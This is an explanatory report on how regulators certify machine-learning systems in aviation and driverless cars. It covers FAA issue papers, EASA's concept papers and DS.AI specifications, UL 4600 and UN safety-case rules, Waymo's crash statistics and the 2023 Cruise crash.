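Even for low-risk functions, this route has practical limits. An issue paper belongs to one project and may contain trade secrets, so the next applicant may never see what the FAA accepted. Two companies could face different requirements for similar networks without either knowing. The FAA will also need many specialists if every small advisory function takes over a year to negotiate.

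An agreement with the FAA does not bind other authorities. AIA, the trade association for American aerospace companies, wants regulators to recognise each other's safety findings so that a manufacturer can design a product in one place and sell it everywhere. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest that the FAA and EASA agree on shared issue papers and publish more detailed ones for common uses.

The FAA intended this approach to be temporary. Under its roadmap, the agency would generalise from several issue papers to "certification position papers" on particular uses, due in early 2026, and later to advisory circulars, which had no date. It also scheduled two drafts for late 2024: a policy statement telling applicants to disclose their use of AI early, and a memo listing points for discussion.

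Little progress has been publicly visible since then. In July 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* still described the FAA as developing guidance. On 28 September, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts. *FAA Updates Cockpit-Control Guidance for Touchscreens, Voice Commands* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA published draft guidance on these controls in August, but that guidance deals with human factors. The roadmap had said that human-factors questions should not count as AI issues unless AI brings new risks.

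Congress may push the FAA to move faster through the Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act, a bill mainly about new aircraft such as electric air taxis. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) says the bill would make the FAA publish a plan for improving issue papers. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in 2026 would also have the FAA create "stable policy" on subjects that issue papers commonly address. Mondaq's *Congress Seeks To Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* reports that a Senate committee passed an amended version on 22 July, but the House committee had not yet acted.

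### Can cases grow into a standard?

Supporters of the FAA's approach reply that someone has to certify the first system. Wes Ryan, a former FAA certification specialist who chaired Ford's panel, said the agency wants industry to help teach it through incremental certification. He said there was also uncertainty about glass cockpits, fly-by-wire controls and satellite navigation until someone certified the first version of each. A committee that writes requirements before anyone has tried to meet them may ask for evidence that nobody can produce, or miss problems that only a real project would reveal.

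Aviation regulators turn individual cases into general rules. *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the FAA proposed adding frequently used approvals to Part 25, its regulations for large aeroplanes. EASA is writing general requirements before it approves products, but it still wants the draft standard to reflect experience from current certification projects.

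This reply is persuasive for functions like Recommended Cruise Level, on two conditions. The FAA has to publish enough detail about what it accepted for a committee to use, including failed attempts and the error rates that seemed good enough. Some of the products also have to fly, because an agreement on paper gives people experience with certification but not with how the network performs in service. Collins could learn a good deal about that performance by recording when and why pilots reject the suggested altitude.

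## Europe's aviation regulator writes new specifications for AI

EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and has since worked towards general rules that a company could read before designing a product. Bezzecchi and colleagues call this approach "standards-first" and the FAA's "applications-first". These labels slightly overstate the difference, because companies asked EASA to certify neural networks before it had any rules for them.

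### Guidance that became binding

The roadmap led to a series of concept papers describing what EASA expects to require. EASA published the first in December 2021, partly to give applicants early notice. It covered only AI that assists people. Issue 2 followed in March 2024 and added AI that makes decisions under human oversight, which EASA calls "human-AI teaming".

EASA sorts AI by how much authority it has. The examples in the table are illustrative.

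| AI level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI only processes information in the background | A program sorts recorded flight data overnight |
| 1 | A person, with the AI's help | A camera system points out another aircraft to the pilot |
| 2 | The AI acts, but a person oversees it and can override it | The system steers around the other aircraft unless the pilot intervenes |
| 3 | The AI acts with little or no human intervention at the time | A cargo drone avoids other aircraft with nobody watching |

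These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. A Level 1 system only gives advice, but its failure could still be serious if the pilot has no other way to notice a mistake.

The concept papers are not law, but four months after publishing the first one, EASA made its guidance binding on any company to which it applied a new special condition. A special condition is an extra requirement that the agency attaches to a certification when its ordinary specifications do not cover a novel feature. EASA wrote this one in response to applicants who, by early 2022, had proposed putting deep networks into real products. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is three pages long, and its central requirement is that the applicant meet every applicable objective in the first concept paper.

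EASA lists many difficulties with machine learning, including incomplete data and unintended functions. But its legal reason for the condition is narrower, because the gap it identifies in its specifications for small aeroplanes concerns only explainability and ethics. This fits the view of Vidot and colleagues that the law needs little change.

A special condition is still a form of case-by-case approval. EASA and the applicant work out the details in certification review items, the European counterpart of the FAA's issue papers. But EASA published the condition, so every applicant can see the same objectives. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority has also included the text in its own consultation.

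### What an applicant has to show

Suppose a company wants to certify a camera system that draws a box around nearby aircraft on the pilot's display. It is a Level 1 system, and the analysts rate failure to detect an aircraft as major, which makes the function level C. The table applies some of the objectives that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, using invented evidence.

| Objective | What EASA wants | Possible evidence |
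|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Requirements for data quality, and a check that the data meet them | Reviewers check a sample of the labels and confirm that the images include haze and low sun |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Suitable performance measures, tested on independent data | The network finds 97% of aircraft within 3 km on flights the developers have never used |
| LM-03 | A record of the training hardware and software | The team stores a list of versions with the model |
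| LM-04 | A numerical limit on how far performance may fall on new inputs | With 95% confidence, the true detection rate is within one percentage point of the measured one |
| LM-06 | Proof that moving the model to the aircraft's computer does not degrade it | Both versions draw nearly the same boxes on the same images |

LM-04 is the hardest to interpret. Engineers can calculate a useful bound for a finished network but not for the whole training process of a large one, so an applicant would need to know which kind of bound EASA will accept. EASA's research project on approving machine learning, MLEAP, looked for practical methods.

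EASA also asks for two kinds of explanation. The pilot needs enough information to use the output at the time, and here the box may be sufficient, because the pilot can look out of the window at that spot. Engineers and accident investigators need a more technical account, such as heat maps. If nobody can explain the model well enough, EASA expects extra safety measures. The system must also record data for monitoring and investigations.

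Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* describes the ethics objectives, which cover subjects such as privacy, unfair bias, emotional attachment to the AI and loss of skill. Most have little to do with a traffic detector, but loss of skill is relevant. A pilot who gets used to the detector's boxes may look outside less often and so miss aircraft that the network also misses.

### The first approvals, and the limit at level C

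EASA will not initially accept machine learning at levels A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. EASA also accepts only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. It does not lower the assurance level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

The limit is easy to defend for a camera network, because no company could realistically test for the failure rates that apply above level C. But EASA would also refuse a small network at level B even when engineers can check it against a complete table, which is harder to defend. A limit based on the kind of evidence available would be fairer to such systems but harder to administer.

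Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named two likely candidates, traffic detection and runway overrun alerting, which warns pilots when they may be unable to stop on the remaining runway. Both systems give information to pilots, who still fly the aircraft.

There is little sign that either has arrived. In a status paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) lists concept papers, research and rulemaking among its recent AI work, but no approved product. It describes AI that assists aircrew as "being explored". The paper may have left out an approval, but EASA would probably have told other regulators about its first one.

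### How the AI Act reaches aircraft

EASA is moving from guidance to rules because of the EU's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

These requirements apply to aircraft makers only indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, so that the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA prepares the technical drafts of those rules, so it has to translate the Act into terms that fit aviation.

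The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied its high-risk requirements to uses such as recruitment from August 2026 and to safety components of regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that member states were still commenting on a compromise text in March 2026. That text would also amend the aviation law, so the 2024 dates are unsafe to plan around. The Act's dates matter less in aviation than elsewhere, because a manufacturer's duties depend on when the aviation rules change.

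### One specification for seventeen sets of rules

EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, in areas ranging from airworthiness and drones to pilot licensing and ground handling. In Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, EASA proposes a single set of detailed specifications, DS.AI, rather than separate AI clauses for each one. Part A of the notice is an explanatory note, and Part B contains the specifications, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance.

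One reason for a common text is that Article 108 covers only some areas of aviation, and EASA wants a framework that will also let AI spread to the others later. A common text could also keep the requirements consistent. Waller's list of expected uses includes networks that find debris on a runway, obstacles on a drone's delivery pad, and other aircraft in flight. All three depend on whether the training images represent real conditions, and if EASA dealt with that question separately in 17 places, its answers might differ slightly.

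The drawback of a common text is that it has to be general enough to fit every area it covers. Aircraft and air traffic control, for example, use different assurance scales. EASA has left the question of what each requirement means in each area to a second notice.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA and the training company CAE describe the main requirements:

- The applicant classifies the system by its authority and by how much harm a failure could do.
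- A risk assessment covers ordinary failures and hazards specific to AI.
- The applicant defines the operational domain and shows that the training, validation and test data represent it. The datasets must be independent of one another.
- Once the system is in service, the organisation monitors measurable indicators, looks for deviations and keeps records.
- The system does not learn during operation. Engineers retrain it offline and introduce each update through a controlled process.

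Much of this comes from the concept papers. DS.AI covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* (2026). The first issue of the industry standard ARP6983 is narrower, covering only supervised learning, so a company that used an unsupervised method would have requirements but no industry standard explaining how to meet them.

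DS.AI supplements existing standards rather than replacing them, although CAE calls it a "completely new regulatory framework". EASA says that DS.AI builds on existing principles, including development assurance, and the notice does not withdraw DO-178C. The second notice would amend the existing aviation rules to refer to DS.AI.

Those amendments are essential because few applicants will be legally required to follow DS.AI until the binding regulations refer to it. EASA can adopt detailed specifications by its own decision, but only the Commission can change those regulations.

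Progress has been slower than EASA planned. Bailey, in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, reported that the consultation would last three months and that a second notice would follow in 2026. The first consultation ran for four months, until 10 March 2026, according to EASA's consultation list. By 2 December, EASA had opened three numbered notices for public comment in 2026, on aerodromes, environmental protection and large aeroplanes, but none on AI. EASA sometimes consults only member states and selected experts, so a draft may be circulating among them. In its September status paper, EASA still described DS.AI as a proposal and reported no final decision.

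### Credit for making flying safer

Meanwhile, in June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper for comment by 12 August. EASA (2026) says this issue extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from stored facts and logical rules.

Under the draft's new "net safety benefit" provision, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could have its required assurance level reduced by one, according to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each request.

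Suppose, for illustration, that 100 runway overruns occur in every 100 million landings. An alerting system prevents 80 of them but causes one accident through false warnings, which leaves 21 accidents. If less rigorous development made the system ten times as likely to cause an accident, the total would be 30, still far below 100. Requiring more rigorous development could therefore lead to more deaths if it kept the system out of aircraft.

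But if the system prevents only five overruns, the total with less rigorous development is 95 + 10 = 105, which is worse than having no system. The argument depends on an estimate of the benefit, which nobody can measure well until the system has been in service. The reduction could also weaken the limit at level C, because if EASA allowed it for a level B function, that function would drop to level C and become eligible for machine learning, even though a failure would be just as dangerous as before.

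"Shadow operations" could supply some of the missing evidence. The system runs on real flights and engineers record its outputs, but nobody acts on them. One hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours each would produce 300,000 hours in one year. If no major failures occurred, that would be enough by the 3/p rule to support the guideline rate for them. The same fleet would need a century to support the rate for hazardous failures. Engineers also need to know the right answers to check the outputs. They can compare a traffic detector's outputs with transponder signals, but that would not reveal a missed glider that had no transponder.

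At Level 3, the draft would let an independent oversight system replace a human monitor. This resembles a safety cage and has the same weakness if the oversight system is itself a neural network.

### Rules before experience

A company that knows the rules early can collect the right evidence from the start. If the team behind the traffic detector learned after two years that EASA wanted the weather recorded for every image, it might have to repeat its flights. Published objectives also make EASA less likely to treat similar applicants differently, which is a risk with the FAA's private issue papers.

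EASA has delivered only part of this predictability. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) that learning assurance relies on a clear definition of the operational domain, but that developers get no further guidance on how to write one. They propose their own tabular format for it. So an applicant can know that EASA will ask for a definition, but not whether a particular one is detailed enough.

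Writing the rules first also leaves EASA with little experience to base them on. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035. If he is right, DS.AI contains requirements for systems that nobody will certify for another nine years. EASA's trial projects with companies help, but they do not show how pilots behave after a thousand hours with a system.

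EASA's rules describe what an applicant must achieve, and the industry standard, ARP6983, is supposed to supply much of the method. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's main worry is whether the standard will be ready in time for the agency's rulemaking. EASA has also set conditions for recognising the standard, including that it cover air traffic management as well as aircraft.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has a different objection. It told Halldale that rules should not give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable there, and wants AI certified to the same standards as everything else on board. Taken literally, this would rule out most deep networks, because those standards require traceable, readable code. The association has a stronger case when it says that the label "AI" should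 not justify weaker control. EASA agrees, and holds that different evidence can provide the same level of safety.

CAE is more favourable, but it belonged to the group that helped develop the notice, along with Amazon, Boeing, Thales and the FAA.

### Selling the same network twice

Aviation authorities do not normally repeat each other's work. The safety agreement between the EU and the United States lets each accept many of the other's findings, which is practical because both recognise the same standards. A company that has shown the FAA that its software complies with DO-178C does not have to make a new software case for EASA.

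Neural networks have no shared standard yet, and the FAA and EASA ask for different things. EASA wrote its special condition for explainability and ethics, but the FAA's six properties of a trained model include neither.

Suppose selling a function like Collins's cruise-level adviser in Europe would earn its maker €3 million. The company would go ahead if EASA accepted most of the FAA's findings and the remaining work cost €1 million, but not if building a separate case cost €5 million. The extra cost is most likely to stop modest advisory functions, because they earn the least, and these are the functions both authorities want to gain experience with.

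Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for companies that would bear these costs, warn that duplicated certification could make machine learning in aircraft uneconomic. They want both authorities to recognise ARP6983 once it is published, accept each other's findings on AI wherever possible, and run joint certification projects. The FAA already takes part in EASA's rulemaking group, which is a modest start. In the meantime, Bezzecchi and colleagues advise companies to design ML components to meet the stricter authority's requirements on each point. This advice is especially sensible for training data, because years after the flights a company cannot easily reconstruct how it collected its images.

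## Approving driverless cars on a safety case

The FAA and EASA are working out how to approve one neural network inside an otherwise conventional aircraft. Neural networks are harder to isolate in a driverless car. They may recognise objects, predict what other road users will do and help choose the car's path, with no driver to correct them. Some standards writers and regulators therefore ask the developer to argue that the whole vehicle is safe. The developer chooses its own methods and justifies them in a safety case, instead of working through a fixed list like the 75 techniques in Part 6 of ISO 26262.

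### How UL 4600 works

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision. Its third edition added driverless lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard does not require any particular technology. UL also says the standard sets no pass marks for performance and no acceptable level of risk, so developers have to choose and defend their own.

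The standard prescribes a set of topics that every safety case must address, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. They include risk analysis, testing, software tools, data, and how the vehicle deals with people who aren't driving it. The standard also includes lists of prompts to remind developers of things that are easy to forget. GlobalSpec quotes one situation from the standard's scope, in which several injured people at the exits of a building call driverless taxis to take them to urgent care. A team that had thought only about ordinary passengers would have to decide what its cars should do.

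For machine learning, the developer has to consider what happens if the training or test data are wrong, incomplete or biased, or if the simulations are inaccurate. The standard's scope section, reproduced in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, so teams should add prompts of their own.

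*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes UL 4600 as a complement to the existing car standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which it considers insufficient for highly automated cars. A developer can use ISO 26262 to support claims about the car's computers and brakes, and ISO 21448 to support claims about the weaknesses of its sensors. UL 4600 covers the argument that connects these claims.

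### Detecting pedestrians at night

A hypothetical driverless taxi travels at up to 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Its safety case begins with the claim that the taxi is acceptably safe on certain city streets. One supporting claim is that it detects pedestrians at night in time to stop. With a delay of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the taxi needs about 26 metres to stop, so the team requires detection at 40 metres. The team then breaks this claim into smaller ones.

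| Smaller claim | Evidence | A question an assessor might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 at 40 metres | 3,000 independent night-time encounters without a miss | Did the team retrain the network after seeing these results? |
| The encounters represent the streets the taxi will use | A comparison with a survey of those streets | Do they include dark coats, wheelchairs and unlit roads? |
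| Lidar finds pedestrians that the camera misses | Tests with the camera covered | Does heavy rain affect both sensors? |
| The taxi brakes correctly after a detection | Records of work under ISO 26262 | Does every requirement lead to code and a test? |
| The miss rate stays this low in service | A weekly count of late detections | Who sees the count, and can they stop the fleet? |

Suppose an assessor finds that 2,900 of the 3,000 encounters took place under street lights. By the 3/p rule, the other 100 support only a miss rate below 3% on unlit roads. The team could collect more data, exclude unlit roads from the operational design domain, or make the taxi drive more slowly there. At 8 metres per second it would need only about 9 metres to stop. The safety case connects the test result to a particular claim, which makes it easier to notice that the result doesn't fully support the claim.

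The weekly count is a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a limit, used to check whether a claim still holds. UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking* lists a more precise definition of these indicators among the changes in the third edition. If the fleet passes 20,000 pedestrians a week at night, the claim allows 20 late detections. Fifty would be strong evidence that the claim is false, even if the taxis had not hit anyone.

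### The United Nations regulation

Safety cases are also becoming part of international vehicle rules. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The rules come in two texts because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement that includes the United States, and each country decides how to use it in its own law.

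Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of governments object. The United Nations (2026) notified them of it on 30 July, and they have six months to respond. Even then, national authorities will have to approve vehicles, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft Global Technical Regulation, describes four main elements:

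- **Safety management.** The manufacturer must manage safety from development until after the cars are on the road. Internal and independent external auditors check regularly that it does.
- **The safety case.** The manufacturer argues, with evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk within its operational design domain.
- **Tests.** The evidence comes from test tracks, real roads and simulation. The manufacturer has to show that its simulations are credible, and the authority may ask for demonstrations or more tests.
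- **Monitoring in service.** The manufacturer investigates safety-relevant events, reports them to the authorities and updates its list of hazards. The car must also store data about how the system performed.

The draft regulation requires an automated driving system to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Sidley notes that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements. A manufacturer therefore knows what kinds of evidence to submit, but not what miss rate an authority will accept.

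The rules do not require any specific technology either, so a manufacturer could submit an end-to-end network, the kind Salay and colleagues wanted to keep out of safety-critical systems. Its safety case would be harder to write, because if the network has no separate pedestrian detector, the team has no detector miss rate to measure and must rely more on tests of the whole car. In October, Japan proposed studying whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, partly because investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026, a site that tracks these negotiations).

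### Driverless taxis without federal approval

Alphabet's Waymo, the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, relies heavily on DNNs. No federal authority certified its driving software before it carried passengers. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and as of March 2026 no federal safety standard covered automated driving systems. States can add their own conditions, such as the permit California requires.

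NHTSA mostly acts once cars are on the road, by investigating defects and ordering recalls. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. In 2026 NHTSA asked to renew a reduced version of that requirement.

Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a flexible argument about unreasonable risk. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. Safety cases are one of the proposed topics, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

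Waymo already prepares a safety case before it releases a new version of its system, but no federal rule requires NHTSA's approval first.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences. The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crash count, with the human rate taken as exact.

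| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |

These differences are large, and chance can't plausibly explain them. They have also lasted as the fleet has grown. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections over 56.7 million miles, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. The reduction is still 96% after 271.3 million miles.

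Waymo produced both sets of figures, which is a reason for caution, but the crash reports are available to other researchers and the 2025 study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reduction was still 90% when compared with people driving newer cars with modern safety features.

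One possible weakness is that Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, human drivers would be expected to have about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer than human drivers.

A bigger issue is that the comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers. The UN rules set a stricter standard, a competent and careful driver. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average, the expected number would be 512, and Waymo's 183 would be 64% lower. So Waymo may well meet the stricter standard too, but nobody has good data on how many miles careful people drive.

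The results also apply only to the kind of driving Waymo compared, which excludes motorways and takes place in cities with little snow. Waymo adjusts for where in a city its cars drive, but not for the time of day. A good record for Waymo is also no evidence that another company's cars are safe.

### Fatal crashes and software updates

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough. At an assumed round rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about 2.7 fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has covered. A system only as safe as a human driver would have a 7% chance of covering that distance without a fatal crash.

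If Waymo's true fatal crash rate were half the human rate, it would need to drive about 1.2 billion miles to show this convincingly. Over that distance, it would expect six fatal crashes, compared with 12 for human drivers. At its early 2026 pace of about 100 million miles in six months, Waymo would need over four more years to reach that distance.

Updates cause a different problem, because Waymo's total combines many versions of its software and hardware. By the 3/p rule, a new version would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that its rate is lower than the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. The fleet covers that distance in less than four weeks.

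Finding out whether the new version is worse than the old one takes much longer. Waymo has had about one serious-injury crash per 90 million miles. If an update doubled that rate, the fleet would have roughly one extra crash of this kind in five months, and nobody could tell whether the update or bad luck had caused it. Waymo would probably have released other updates by then.

Before releasing a new version, Waymo decides whether it is safe enough by testing it against criteria in its safety framework. Waymo agrees that it cannot make this decision from its crash record, but the record can help show whether the process has worked in the past.

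### Who checks the argument?

The developer writes the safety case and wants to sell the product, so it has an incentive to look for evidence that the product is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. This has happened in aviation. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe.

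UL 4600 gives limited protection against this. Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes an assessor who mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Under self-assessment, experts from the development team can judge the technical content. The developer does not have to show the technical details to the public or any outside body, and the assessment report covers only how far the safety case meets the standard. An outsider would therefore not learn that nearly all of the 3,000 night-time encounters took place under street lights.

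Consumer Reports (2026) warned NHTSA that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It wants the agency or independent experts to check the developer's claims. This would help, provided the experts can see the underlying data and the developer cannot replace them if it dislikes their findings.

Experts also need to understand machine learning. When officials discussed the draft UN regulation in January, Switzerland asked whether its competence requirements for approval authorities also covered authorities that receive another country's approval. The United Kingdom replied that they applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This limit makes sense if countries are to recognise each other's work, but a weak assessment in one country could then put unsafe cars on the roads of many others.

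Even a competent authority will have to interpret some of the rules itself. In September the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 lack instructions for assessing them. Governments set up a workshop in October to exchange experience and interpretations. The Netherlands has proposed an additional management system for AI, covering data, model development and changes. This would give auditors more to examine, but they could not judge from it alone whether a network performs well enough.

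The remaining objection is that the best evidence comes only after the cars are on public roads, where pedestrians and other drivers take part in the experiment without having agreed to it. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that waiting for nearly perfect cars could lead to more deaths than introducing cars slightly safer than human drivers. This is a good argument for expanding a service with a strong record, but it is less convincing for a company's first driverless cars, because nobody yet knows whether they are safer than human drivers.

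Developers can reduce the risk by starting with a few cars in easy conditions and watching indicators that give a warning before anyone gets hurt. The European Commission tested two such indicators on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better one, based on the distance to the vehicle in front, rated a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because crashes are rare, most individual alarms would still be false, so such indicators are probably more useful for spotting trends across a fleet.

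### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A crash on 2 October 2023 is a good test of these safeguards. A human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

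Cruise's crash rate could not have revealed this danger in advance because the combination of events was so unusual. Performance indicators would probably have missed it too, unless someone had thought to count how often the software misjudged the type of collision. A good safety case would have been more likely to reveal it, because it would need to claim that the car does not move after a crash if someone may be underneath it, and an assessor could have asked how the car would detect this. The third edition of UL 4600, published almost seven months earlier, had added requirements on behaviour after an incident. But the standard was voluntary, and such requirements only help if the team takes them seriously.

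Cruise's behaviour afterwards also showed that monitoring in service can't depend only on what the company chooses to tell the regulator. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA. The UN rules on stored data should help, because investigators could compare the manufacturer's account with the car's record.

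Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars and changed how they respond after a collision. This protected people from a repeat of the failure, but only after someone had been seriously injured. Prior approval might not have prevented the crash, but it would have given an outside assessor a chance to ask about this kind of failure beforehand.

### What happens to the older standards

UL 4600 and the UN rules change how a developer argues that the whole vehicle is safe, but the developer still needs the older standards for most of the conventional parts. In the night-time example, a perfect pedestrian detector would not help if a bug stopped the brakes from responding, so the safety case uses the ISO 26262 records as evidence about the brake software.

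Governments are keeping their existing vehicle regulations too. Alongside the new UN rules, expert groups prepared 93 amendments to existing regulations so that they would also suit automated vehicles. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes the agency's study of how 81 federal standards apply to new designs, including cars with automated driving systems. Consumer Reports insists that submitting a safety case should not excuse a manufacturer from meeting those standards.

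UL 4600 lets developers choose their design process, so a developer could try to justify its brake software without ISO 26262. The developer would then have to explain why its own methods were just as good, and an assessor would probably compare them with ISO 26262 anyway.
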